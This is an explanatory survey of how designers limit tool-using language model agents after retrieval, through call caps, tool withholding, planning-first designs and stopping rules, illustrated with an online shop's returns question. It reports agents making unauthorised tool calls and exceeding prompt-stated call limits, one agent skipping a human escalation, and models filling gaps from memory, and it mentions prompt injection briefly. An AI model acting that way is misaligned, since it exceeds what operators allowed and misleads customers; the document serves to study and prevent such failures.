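# Bounded final answers in tool-using language model agents: limiting what a model may do after it has retrieved evidence

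## What happens between a tool result and the answer

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own, it has no access to a shop's order records, this morning's prices or anything else outside its training data and the text it has just received. A tool-using agent combines a language model with software that provides this access. The model makes a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to run a function such as a web search or a database lookup. The software then adds the function's output, called the tool result, to the text the model reads next. The agent loop is the cycle in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and then either calls again or answers.

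A bounded final answer is one the model writes under limits that apply once it has retrieved its evidence. These limits can cover how many more calls the model can make, which tools it can still use, what evidence it reads and what it may claim. They matter because the basic loop doesn't force a model that already has the facts to use them or to stop.

### A question about a return

On 20 November, a customer of an online shop asks whether they can still return an order. The shop's agent has two tools. An order lookup returns the record for a given order number, and a policy search returns passages from the shop's help pages.

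The shop's software first sends the model the customer's question, the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the two tools and today's date. The date is included because the model has no clock and neither tool returns the date. The model responds with a tool call containing the name of the order lookup tool and the customer's order number. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits the request; the application's code extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends back the output.

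Here the output is a delivery date, 3 November. The software now makes a second request, which repeats the first and adds the model's tool call and the result. The repetition is necessary because the model retains nothing from one request to the next and can use only what the software includes. The model's second response is a call to the policy search, which returns a passage stating that customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery. The third request includes both results. The model's third response is plain text with no tool call: the order arrived on 3 November and the shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the customer has until 3 December, 13 days from now. This third call to the model is the final call, which writes the answer once retrieval has ended.

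The answer needs both lookups, and many other workplace questions also need more than one. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit AI*, wrote 100 questions about a small invented workplace whose facts were spread across documents, a task list and chat messages. On the 32 questions in their main test set that required at least two of these sources, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 84% with access to all three and 41% with the documents alone.

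The interleaved loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a Google model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia. The paper capped the loop at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, after finding that more steps did not help. One frequent failure was that the model kept repeating the same thought and action. In one variant, when a run reached the cap without an answer, the model answered from memory, using reasoning alone and no lookups.

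### What an unrestricted model may do next

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes tool use in five steps, the last of which is to "receive a final response from the model (or more tool calls)". After a tool returns a result, such as a delivery date or a policy passage, an unrestricted model can continue in four ways.

After a tool result, the model can call another tool. Some further calls are useful. For example, a second policy search might find that a shop extends its return period before Christmas, as many do. Others only repeat a lookup in slightly different words. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models) that without limits, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself, which can take a long time on open-ended requests.

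After a tool returns a result, the model can take further actions before it answers. Suppose a shop gives its model a search tool and a tool that issues refunds, which is one of OpenAI's own examples of a tool. If a customer asks only whether a return is possible, the model can still call the refund tool as easily as it can search. The final answer may not show which tools the model called. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports three runs of an agent on a synthetic trading record that contained a negative price. The agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but in only one did it also call a simulated tool for escalating the case to a human.

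The model can answer from memory. For example, a model that has seen the delivery date could skip the policy search, assume the common return period of thirty days, and still produce a fluent reply. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports this pattern in a system where one model directs several others. When the directing model ran without a reasoning phase, it often stopped at a plausible guess from memory and never checked it against a source.

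Or it can answer from the evidence, as in the run that ended with 13 days.

The surrounding software can easily distinguish a tool call from an answer by format, but format doesn't show whether an answer came from memory or from evidence. Both kinds of answer are plain text, and in the returns case they might be word for word the same.

### What a designer can limit

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of further calls, which is meant to prevent runaway cost and delay. Each further call sends the whole run through the model again, along with the last tool result. In Anthropic's toolkit, the cap must leave room for the final text-only response, which counts as a turn. The returns question therefore needs three turns, and a cap of two would end the run with an error and no answer for the customer.

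Limits on the available tools are mainly meant to prevent harmful actions. The shop might keep the two lookups and withhold the refund tool, or withhold all tools once both results are in. OpenAI's interface has a setting for each choice, one that restricts calls to a listed subset of tools and one that turns calls off. Having fewer tools available also reduces the damage from prompt injection, in which the model treats text inside retrieved material as an instruction.

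A designer can also limit the evidence the model reads, to prevent distraction. An order record may have forty fields, and a policy search may return passages on gift cards and damaged goods along with the one on returns. Unless the software removes some of this text, the model receives all of it again in every later call. For the final call, the shop could pass only the delivery date, the returns passage and today's date.

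Finally, the answer should leave out claims that the tool results don't support. Neither tool result mentions postage, so the answer should not promise free postage, even if that is common. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) calls this kind of error over-specification.

In that evaluation's example, a student asks which documents a country requires for study there. The reference lists documents A and B, and the model adds a plausible C or D.

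### Supported answers and true answers

Correctness and faithfulness are separate standards for an answer given after a tool result. The answer is correct if it is true or, in a test, if it matches the reference answer. It is faithful to the degree that the tool results support its claims, whether or not those results are true. Gupta and colleagues make this distinction, and Khatchadourian adds that the support must come from the evidence available in the same run, so a lookup from an earlier run does not count.

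An answer can be faithful to the tool results and still be false, because the results themselves can be wrong. Suppose the shop cut its return period to 14 days on 1 November, but the policy search still finds the old page. The model reports that 13 days are left, as the tool results imply, but the period ended on 17 November, and the customer will post a parcel that the shop refuses. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes a real failure of this type, in which a web search returned a wrong identifier and another agent computed a wrong result from it. The model already had the right value in memory, so relying on the evidence did harm in that case.

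An answer can also be true but unsupported. Suppose instead that the period is still 30 days but the policy search returns nothing, and the model fills in "30 days" from memory. The customer gets the right deadline by luck, but the same behaviour would produce a wrong one in a shop with a 14-day period. A test that scores only final answers would not reveal this problem in advance. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) criticises such tests for this reason, and its benchmark labels each claim by both source and correctness.

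Language models often answer questions when the evidence they were given does not contain the answer. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models the same questions twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with a passage that lacked the key information. They told every model to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it did not contain the answer. For 35 of the 39 models, answering when the information was missing was clearly a more common error than declining to answer when it was present. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage did not contain it, and within most model families, larger models did so more often. These were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

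Abstention, an explicit statement that the evidence does not allow an answer, can be faithful to the evidence and still be marked incorrect. For example, "I could not find the return policy" is faithful when the search returned nothing, but a test with a reference answer of 13 days will mark it incorrect.

Some researchers use the word faithfulness more narrowly. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to produce it. If a model produces "Berlin" from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree, the citation is unfaithful in this sense. Up to 57% of citations in the paper's experiment were of this kind. The wider sense, support alone, is more practical for limiting answers because a checker needs only the answer and the tool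 results, while the narrower sense requires experiments on the model.

### Enforced limits and requested limits

If the shop does not want its agent to issue refunds, it can say so in the prompt, have its software inspect and reject each refund call, or never give the model a refund tool. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, call these levels of assurance prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound. A prompt-only limit fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides the instruction. A code-checked limit fails only if the check has a bug. Under a capability-bound limit, the model has no refund tool to call. The word "bound" properly applies only to limits that software enforces, not to instructions in a prompt.

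Agent systems often rely on prompt instructions to constrain the model. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where the program calls a model. The programs enforced 78% of all constraints in code, but 67% of the constraints in the prompt or the accompanying request settings appeared only in the prompt.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites figures from an earlier experiment in which withholding forbidden tools worked better than relying on the prompt. Under prompt-only control, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. A list of permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate but still left it between 4% and 37%. Filtering the forbidden tools out of the model's list reduced it to zero, as expected, since a model can hardly use a tool that the software does not offer.

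Agents can also exceed a limit on model calls when only the prompt states it. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, had agents translate physics code from Fortran to C++ in similar loops, with a limit of 30 model calls for each working phase. In the three runs where only the prompt stated the limit, phases frequently exceeded it, and one reached 67 calls. In the eight runs where code enforced the limit, no phase exceeded it. The two groups also used different agent software, which makes their costs harder to compare but is unlikely to explain why a phase used more than twice its limit.

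Instructions in the prompt are also less reliable in a long run. When the text approaches the maximum length that the model can read, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A check in code does not depend on that text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supports such checks through hooks, which are commands that the software runs at fixed points in the loop, whatever the model outputs.

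When enforcement rejects a tool call, the agent has used up a model call and the model must find another route. Even so, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small code checks on tool arguments and database records, run before an action, improved both safety and task success on its benchmark. Designers can sometimes remove the opportunity for error altogether. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in an argument that the application already has. For example, if a shop's software supplies the order number itself, no wording in the conversation can lead the model to look up another customer's order.

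Software can limit calls, tools and evidence directly because it controls them before the model writes anything. Claims are harder to limit because they exist only once the text does, so the software must either check them afterwards or instruct the model beforehand. OpenAI's sample code for a horoscope tool uses an instruction. The request that follows the tool result tells the model to respond only with a horoscope generated by a tool, and it leaves the tool available for another call. Zhang and colleagues also used an instruction when they told their 39 models to use only the passage.

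## Choosing how many model calls may follow retrieval

A limit on model calls is easy to enforce, but choosing the number is harder. The strictest design sends a tool's output straight to the customer, and the model writes nothing more. A looser design allows one final call, and a slightly looser one also allows one attempt to repair a failed retrieval before that call. Still looser designs use one call to draft the answer and another to rewrite it, or run an open loop until the model stops or reaches a cap. More calls give the model more chances to recover from a poor search, but they also cost more and give it more chances to add something the tools never returned.

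### Returning the tool's output with no further call

LlamaIndex and LangChain, two open-source toolkits for building agents, let a developer set a tool to return-direct. When the model calls such a tool, the software runs it, sends its output to the user and ends the loop. The setting is off by default in LangChain (*return_direct*). When it is off, the model can rewrite the result using the earlier conversation or call another tool (LlamaIndex, *Tools*).

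LlamaIndex's *Controlling Agent Reasoning Loop with Return Direct Tools* uses a restaurant booking example. The tools that create and confirm a booking are return-direct, while the tool that fills in the details is not. When a customer asks for a table at around 5pm, the model calls the creation tool, and the customer receives that tool's fixed text, which asks for a name, email address, phone number, date and time. The model had no opportunity to change this text, although the customer had just suggested a time and a final model call could have taken that into account.

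Later in the example, the customer gives the date as April 5, and the model records it as 5 April 2023. The customer never mentioned a year, and the prompt told the model not to make up details. The confirmation tool then returns only the booking's ID and the word "confirmed", so the customer cannot see the added year. Return-direct stops the model from altering a tool's output, but not from passing the tool wrong arguments. In the online shop, if the model passed the wrong order number, the customer would receive an accurate record of somebody else's order.

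A customer who asks about a return and receives only the order record still has to find the policy. The shop could write a third tool that looks up the order, reads the current return period, adds the days and returns a sentence with the deadline. The model would then only have to choose that tool. This works for requests that are common and uniform enough to justify the programming. It would not help a customer who asks whether they can return the item after opening the box.

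LlamaIndex ends the loop only if the model called the return-direct tool and no other. In Bitcot_Kaushal's *Handling Direct Tool Responses and Output Extraction with MCP Tools in LangGraph*, a thread on LangChain's forum, another developer describes a similar rule for create_agent, LangChain's ready-made agent. If the model requests several tools at once, the loop ends only when all of them are return-direct. The same question could therefore produce either the tool's own text or a model's paraphrase, depending on which other tools the model requested.

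A "direct" answer may still be written by a model. LlamaIndex lets developers wrap a whole agent as a tool. If the shop's policy search were an agent that summarised help pages, return-direct would skip the outer model's rewriting and deliver the inner model's summary unchecked.

In *Prevent last LLM call after tool calls*, on the same forum, eric-burel objected that the developer must decide in advance which tools end the loop, even though the same tool may be the last step for one question and an intermediate step for another. eric-burel suggested letting the model attach a "done" flag to its tool call, which would skip the last model call without fixing the tools' roles. But the model would have to decide that a result is good enough before seeing it. If the policy search found nothing, the customer would receive the empty result.

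### One final call

A single final call lets the model combine results and put them in ordinary language. This call is optional in AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Agents*, AutoGen's standard agent returns the tool's output as its answer by default. If the developer sets reflect_on_tool_use to true, the agent calls the model once more to read the output and write the response. Microsoft suggests this for tools whose output is not well-formed natural language, which would include most order lookups. The option is on by default when the developer asks for an answer in a fixed data format.

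AutoGen limits retrieval by capping the number of iterations, each of which is one model call followed by the tool calls it requests. The default maximum is one. That is enough for the returns question if the model requests the order lookup and the policy search together, which it can do because neither depends on the other. It then answers in its second call, one call fewer than in the run described earlier. If it requests only the order lookup, it has used its one iteration, and the final call has a delivery date but no policy. The model then has to abstain or supply a return period from memory. Raising max_tool_iterations to two gives the model a chance to search for the policy before it answers.

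Microsoft's newer Agent Framework does not keep these defaults. The same teams built it, and Microsoft describes it as AutoGen's direct successor. Microsoft warns in the migration guide that the new agent keeps calling tools until it can return a final answer, with built-in protection against infinite loops. Developers who relied on AutoGen's default of one iteration would lose that limit when they migrate unless they set a new one.

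One final call suits questions whose lookups the designer can predict and whose results need some combining or explanation. If a search fails, the model cannot search again and can only report the gap.

### One final call and at most one repair

A designer can have the model plan all the lookups before the software runs any of them. An early example is ReWOO, which Xu, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023 to avoid calling the model again after every result. A planner writes the full sequence of tool calls, a worker carries them out, and a solver writes the answer from the results. Planning first also helps with security, because the retrieved text can't change the plan.

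*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) keeps this structure and adds one chance to fix a plan that has gone wrong. Its procedure has up to six stages, only three of which use a language model.

It begins with a planning call, which Enabe calls the profile stage. For the returns question, the model would read the question, the tool descriptions and the shop's rules, then produce a structured plan to look up the order and search for the return period. The plan also includes the model's confidence, its assumptions and possible points of failure. It can contain conditional rules, such as searching for the terms on sale items if the order record shows a discount. Code rejects the plan if it names a tool that does not exist or contains an argument in the wrong form.

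Code then routes the plan by computing a risk score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of five components, which cover the data's structure, the plan, the method, the scale of the task and past runs. With a low score, the software runs the plan exactly as written. A medium score turns on the conditional rules. A high score also marks the run as likely to need repair. The mark is only a warning, because in Enabe's algorithm a later check decides whether repair happens, regardless of the risk score.

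In the execution stage, code runs the tools in order without calling the model. It can copy values from one result into the next tool call, for example by adding the product category from the order record to the policy search. If a tool fails, the code can retry it with arguments changed by a fixed rule.

Next, code checks the record of the run. It starts with a trust score of 1 and subtracts penalties for failed steps, empty results, very short results, conditional rules that fired and other diagnostic problems, stopping at 0. Suppose an empty result lowers the score by 0.3 and the shop requires at least 0.8. If the policy search returns nothing, the score falls to 0.7 and the code starts a repair. A failure that makes the plan unworkable triggers a repair regardless of the score.

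The repair stage is a second model call. The model reads the question, the original plan, the record of the run and the list of problems, and returns a revised plan, perhaps with a search for "refunds and exchanges". It is instructed not to answer the customer yet. Code runs the revised plan and verifies the new record, but there is no second repair if the score is still too low.

Finally, the model writes the answer from the question, the tool results and any warnings from the verification. If both searches failed, it should pass that warning on to the customer.

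#### Counting the calls

Enabe proves by simple counting that the design needs only two or three model calls. Every run has one planning call and one final call, and the rules permit at most one repair call between them.

Let L be the number of steps in the original plan, L# the number in the repaired plan (zero if there is no repair), and N the maximum number of retries for each step. Code attempts each step at most 1 + N times, so the tools run at most (L + L#)(1 + N) times.

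With five planned steps, three repaired steps and one retry per step, the software makes at most (5 + 3)(1 + 1) = 16 tool runs and three model calls. If nothing fails, it runs five tools and calls the model twice.

A ReAct-style loop needs six model calls for the same five tool steps, five to request the tools and one to write the answer. Each call's input includes all earlier tool results, so the second call includes one result, the third includes two, and the sixth includes all five. The model therefore processes 15 tool results in total, counting repeats. With a plan that needs no repair, it processes each of the five results once, in the final call. For a task of twenty steps, the loop would need 21 model calls, while the planned design would still need two or three.

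The proof does not cover some model calls that can happen in practice. If code cannot parse the first plan, Enabe's implementation permits one more planning call, so a run that also needs repair can make four model calls. That count excludes any calls made inside a tool, such as a policy search that uses its own model to summarise pages. A shop that promises a maximum cost per question has to include both in its calculation.

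#### Where planning first helps

Enabe compared Profile-Then-Reason with a ReAct loop of at most eight rounds. Four models answered 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, using Wikipedia search and lookup. Profile-Then-Reason scored higher in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Models that did better with Profile-Then-Reason | Average difference from ReAct, in percentage points |
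|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Real Google queries | 4 of 4 | +29.2 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 4 of 4 | +26.5 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 3 of 4 | +12.9 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | 3 of 4 | +7.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | Multiple-choice algebra | 1 of 4 | −12.0 |
| HotPotQA | Questions that need two or more articles | 1 of 4 | −13.2 |

The pattern is largely what one would expect from the design. For a trivia question, the model can usually tell from the wording what to search for, but in HotPotQA the second search often depends on the result of the first. To find out which university the director of *Inception* attended, an agent must first learn who the director was. Code can copy a product category from a labelled field in an order record, but it is much harder to write a fixed rule that finds the right name in an encyclopedia article.

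The algebra result has less to do with retrieval. Enabe suggests that having to write a structured plan interferes with free symbolic reasoning. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, which scored 78% with ReAct and 32% with Profile-Then-Reason. On GSM8K most models did better with the plan, but Wikipedia is of little use for arithmetic and the planned version cost more.

The size of the gains is uncertain. Enabe ran each combination once and warns that differences below about ten points may be chance. Five of the 16 wins and three of the eight losses are that small. The scoring also required an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring differences such as capitalization and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% on NQ-Open with ReAct, which is implausibly low for a capable model with access to Wikipedia. It may have given right answers in full sentences that the scorer rejected. If so, part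 of the advantage on that benchmark comes from the form of the answers rather than the limit on calls.

The savings were also modest. The whole experiment cost $6.29 with Profile-Then-Reason, 12% less than the $7.12 it cost with ReAct, and ReAct was cheaper on three of the six benchmarks. Making fewer calls does not save much when the questions are short and the planning prompt is long. Enabe concludes that a designer should choose between the two according to the task, perhaps with software that sends each question to one or the other.

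An agent that plans first can still make many model calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), the agent that plans everything in advance may replan up to eight times after failures, so it can write up to nine plans for one question. Enabe's bound comes from the rule that permits only one repair.

#### What the verification leaves out

The verification stage checks how the run went but ignores the content of the results. Suppose again that the shop has cut its return period to 14 days but the policy search finds the old page. The search succeeds and returns a passage of normal length, so the trust score stays at 1. The check also runs before the final call, so it cannot detect a promise of free postage that the model adds while writing the answer.

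Enabe requires the answer to rest on the tool results by instructing the model, in the final call's prompt, to refer to them, repeat any warnings and not make up figures. In Weng and colleagues' terms, this restriction on claims is prompt-only, whereas code checks the number of calls.

This design fits questions whose steps are mostly predictable but whose searches sometimes fail. The returns question is an example, because the shop always needs both the order and the policy, and it can use the repair to try different search terms.

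### A draft followed by a rewrite

A system can also use an extra model call on the answer itself. In *UrbanAgent*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an agent for requests that involve several city services, such as planning a route around the weather and finding a restaurant on the way. The model first turns the request into a structured task that lists the goal, the firm conditions, the preferences and any missing information. If something essential is missing, such as the user's location, the agent asks for it and stops before calling any tool. Otherwise it runs an open loop until the model produces a draft answer.

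The model then rewrites the draft in a further call, using the structured task and all the tool results. According to Cao and colleagues, it removes descriptions of its own process and needless offers of further help, selects the most relevant evidence and puts it in the form the user requested, then checks the conclusion against the conditions of the task. For the returns question, this design would need about five model calls: one to structure the request, two to request the lookups, one to draft and one to rewrite.

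Cao and colleagues tested UrbanAgent on UrbanEval, their own set of 250 requests, with another language model judging success. Using GPT-5-mini, UrbanAgent completed 71% of the requests, while the best alternatives, AutoGen and a plain tool-calling loop, each completed 61%. Fifty of the requests lacked an essential detail and mainly tested whether the agent would ask for it. On the other 200, UrbanAgent completed 64% and the plain loop 53.5%. UrbanAgent also came first with three other models, though its lead ranged from 14 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to two with DeepSeek-V4-flash.

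UrbanAgent was expensive to run. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. With GPT-5-mini, UrbanAgent used about 118,000 tokens per successful request, compared with about 43,000 for the plain loop and 40,000 for AutoGen.

The results do not show that the rewrite caused the improvement, because Cao and colleagues evaluated the design as a whole and left the contribution of each part to future work. One of their examples suggests that much of the gain came before the rewrite. A user asked for hotels near a railway station in Kunming with rooms on particular dates. All four alternative agents found hotels, but none confirmed whether rooms were available. UrbanAgent checked several hotels for those dates and reported that none had rooms. A rewrite could not have supplied that information unless the agent had already retrieved it.

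In the same example, an agent that planned before acting used 25 model calls on hotels and routes without ever checking for rooms. It completed 47% of all the requests, the lowest rate of the five designs with GPT-5-mini, and used the most tokens. This is further evidence that a plan saves little unless the software also limits what happens when the plan falls short.

The rewrite can keep unsupported claims, because its rule excludes only facts that appear in neither the tool results nor the draft. Suppose the shop's model drafts "You have until 3 December, and return postage is free," but neither lookup returned anything about postage. The rewriting call may keep the promise of free postage because the draft contains it. Cao and colleagues also want the answer to state a limitation when the evidence lacks a detail, but the model applying these instructions still sees the unsupported sentence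 in the draft.

A stricter rule would allow only facts from the tool results and use the draft only for structure and wording, but it would still be an instruction rather than a bound. If the rewriting call fails or returns nothing, the software sends the user the original draft. A shop that relied on the rewrite to remove unsupported claims would therefore need a safer fallback, such as a fixed message that gives the delivery date and links to the policy.

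Rewriting is most useful for long answers that must satisfy several conditions, because a draft can easily make the result hard to find or miss a requirement. For a one-sentence answer about a return deadline, the extra model call has little benefit and could introduce an error.

### An open loop with a cap

The least restrictive option is the basic agent loop with a maximum number of model calls. Within that limit, the number of calls depends on what the model finds.

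This freedom is worthwhile when a result can change the next question. Suppose the order record shows that an outside seller supplied the item. The agent now needs that seller's policy, which might refer to a separate page for electrical goods. A plan written before the first lookup would probably have searched the shop's own policy, and a single repair might not be enough to follow both links. The HotPotQA results are consistent with this, as ReAct did better for three of the four models.

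The designer also has to decide what the cap counts. Cao and colleagues limited each request to 25 model calls or 600 seconds, whichever came first, while both agents in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* could make up to 30 tool calls. Because a model can request several tools in one response, an agent capped at three model calls can make more than two lookups. A shop that pays for each database query should cap tool calls, and one that wants to limit how long customers wait should set a time limit as well.

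For the returns question, a cap of five or six model calls would leave room for the two lookups, a couple of better searches and the answer. Most runs should finish well below the cap, which requires a rule for recognising when the agent has enough evidence.

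## Deciding when retrieval must stop

A good stopping rule ends retrieval when the agent has the evidence it needs, or when more searching is unlikely to find it. The software can't measure either condition directly, so it has to rely on proxies such as the number of calls, the elapsed time, the retrieved documents or the model's assessment of them.

The number of calls alone is a poor guide to when retrieval should stop. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) tested four agents on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research. Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of questions for which an agent had found enough evidence (0.99), but only weakly with the number of calls (0.12). Four agents are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the difference between them is large.

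### A fixed number of calls

The software needs only a counter to enforce a cap. But the same cap can stop retrieval too early on a hard question and let it continue on an easy one after the agent has the answer.

In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) measured the effect of different tool-call budgets. Their agent answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching a network of linked concepts and database tables. They gave it budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls, told it the budget at the start and warned it when about 80% was gone. If the agent used up its budget without choosing to answer, it had to answer with whatever it had found, and they counted the question as truncated.

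| Question set | Truncated with 10 calls | Truncated with 30 calls | Average turns once truncation was rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 questions | 62 (42%) | 3 (2%) | about 11 |
| 258 questions | 118 (46%) | 11 (4%) | about 13 |

On the larger set, accuracy was 63.6% with ten calls, rose sharply up to 30 calls, and then stayed level up to 50. In the main test, the same model scored 87.6% on these questions with up to 45 turns, which roughly indicates where accuracy levelled off.

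A cap on calls has to fit the long runs, not just the average one. Runs on the larger set took about 13 turns on average, but truncation became rare only when the agent had a budget of about 30 calls.

#### Setting a cap from logged runs

To draw the same curve for their own agent, a designer can first run a few hundred typical questions under a generous cap and record how many model calls the agent makes before it answers each one. Suppose the shop does this with 500 questions, and 460 runs finish within four calls and 490 within six. A cap of six would then cut off 2% of runs.

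Next, the designer can rerun the questions at two or three promising caps, compare accuracy, and choose the lowest cap above which accuracy no longer rises enough to justify the extra calls. The logs alone are not enough to make this choice, because a truncated run can still produce a right answer. In the graph agent's test with ten calls, only 140 of the 258 questions were not truncated, but about 164 answers were correct, so at least 24 correct answers came from truncated runs.

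Other researchers have also based caps on the length of long runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of runs that had no fault or only a temporary one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a budget of 50 in one experiment because only 0.8% of BrowseComp questions needed more.

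### A limit on time or cost

A time limit needs a clock, and a cost limit needs the price of everything the agent uses. Liu and colleagues calculate the cost of a question as

C = T + c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + …

where T is the cost of the model's tokens, c₁ is the number of calls to the first tool and P₁ is the price of each call. A question that uses 4 cents of tokens and three searches at half a cent each costs 5.5 cents.

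These limits control what the shop pays for, but they can stop a run for reasons unrelated to its evidence. A slow database might use up the time before the policy search starts, and one very long help page might use up the money. UrbanAgent's time limit, for example, ends a run whether or not the agent is about to find the answer.

Raising an agent's search budget does not necessarily make it search more. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per BrowseComp question whether Liu and colleagues gave it a budget of 30 or 100. When they showed it the remaining budget after each tool result, its accuracy with the budget of 100 rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a budget of ten and the same information, it scored 12.8% at 6.8 cents per question, compared with 12.6% at 9.9 cents for a budget of 100 without that information.

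### No new evidence

An agent that keeps retrieving the same documents has probably exhausted its current line of search. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in seven research agents. In one example, the answer was available after the eighth round of searching, but the agent continued until the 23rd.

One way to measure novelty is as the share of documents in the latest result that the agent has not retrieved before. If a search returns five documents and the agent has already seen four, novelty is 1/5, or 0.2. Software can calculate this without a model.

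The novelty of retrieved documents can be a misleading signal for when to stop. It stays high when the agent keeps finding new but irrelevant documents, so the agent continues searching. It can also fall because the agent keeps rephrasing one bad query, even though a different query would find the answer. Soudani and colleagues therefore combine novelty with three other signals: how much of the question the evidence covers, how much the query differs from the previous one, and whether the query still resembles the original question. A separate model uses these signals to let the agent continue, propose a very different query, or end the search.

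On BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed document collection, this controller reduced searches by 14 per question on average and raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. One agent's searches fell from 78 to 34, and its accuracy rose from 38% to 48%. Another agent had stopped searching too early, and the controller made it search more. The controller's own calls added about 10% to the time the agent spent on reasoning and retrieval.

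The controller still lost evidence on some questions. Among the questions where it ended the search, 18% finished with fewer relevant documents than the same agent had found without the controller, and 35% finished with more. Novelty was the most important signal. When Soudani and colleagues removed it, the best agent's searches fell from 51 to 26 and its accuracy fell from 51% to 43%, so the remaining signals stopped the agent too soon.

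### Evidence for every part of the question

A more direct rule is to stop once the agent has found every fact it needs. In *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026), a model lists these facts before the search begins. For the returns question, they would be the delivery date and the return period. After each search, a small model trained for this task compares every new sentence with every listed fact and labels it a match, a partial match or no match. The software ends retrieval once every fact has a match.

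Roh and Han tested the HALT rule on three sets of questions that each require several facts, using a small agent that rarely stopped before its limit. The rule cut search rounds by 17%, 18% and 2%, with almost no change in accuracy. However, a fixed cap did nearly as well. On HotpotQA, stopping every run after three rounds gave 29.4% accuracy, while HALT scored 30.5% and averaged 4.7 rounds. On another set, the two were about equally accurate, and the cap used a third fewer rounds.

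HALT was more useful for detecting missing evidence. A larger version of the agent almost always stopped on its own, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions it stopped with at least one required fact still unmatched. When the software made these runs continue, accuracy over all HotpotQA questions rose by about 7 points.

Checking can also save time even though the system processes more text. In a timed test on HotpotQA, HALT reduced the average time per question from 47 to 41 seconds. But across the full set, its checking model processed about 6,500 more tokens per question than the agent saved.

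The rule depends on a list of facts that the model writes before it has seen any evidence. The list cannot allow for an outside seller that only the order record reveals, so the rule could accept the shop's own policy and stop too early. The rule can also fail to stop a run at all, so it needs a cap as well. It ended 67.6% of HotpotQA runs when the agent searched a small set of paragraphs, but only 6.4% when the agent searched the whole of Wikipedia.

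*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) uses a similar check to decide whether an agent may declare a task complete. The agent must link every required claim to valid evidence from the run, and the software must be able to reconstruct the claimed value from that evidence. In tests with deliberate faults, this rule allowed none of 288 unsafe completions, while a critic-based check allowed 252. But blocking an unsupported answer does not supply the missing evidence, and in a second experiment the agent recovered in only 18 of 66 runs.

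### The model's own judgement

In the basic agent loop, the model decides when to stop retrieving. The software doesn't have to measure anything, but the model can stop too late or too early. HALT's smaller agent ran to its limit on 78% to 88% of questions, while the larger one often stopped without all the facts. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) also found that models often answer before they have enough support.

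Models may also continue after the evidence shows they cannot succeed. Chen and colleagues gave coding agents tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as files the agent had no permission to edit. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent collected enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, but in 33.5% it still used up all its steps. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The improvement varied by model, and one rarely used the tool. In the shop, the equivalent tool would pass the customer to a member of staff.

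### A software rule that acts on the model's judgement

A model may correctly judge that its searches are failing and still keep searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separated this judgment from the decision to stop and tested whether software could connect the two.

The researchers tested the agent on 300 HotpotQA questions and 292 factual claims from FEVER, a benchmark in which the agent decides whether a claim is true or false. Each question or claim had its own small collection of text. The agent could search the collection, look up a keyword or finish with an answer, and could take at most eight actions. To simulate a failing source, the researchers replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. They averaged success over six conditions: the source failed throughout, failed for only the first one, two or three results, failed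 from the third result onward, or worked normally.

The main tests used four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), along with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The number before the "B" in each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A seventh agent, Search-R1, was trained specifically for search.

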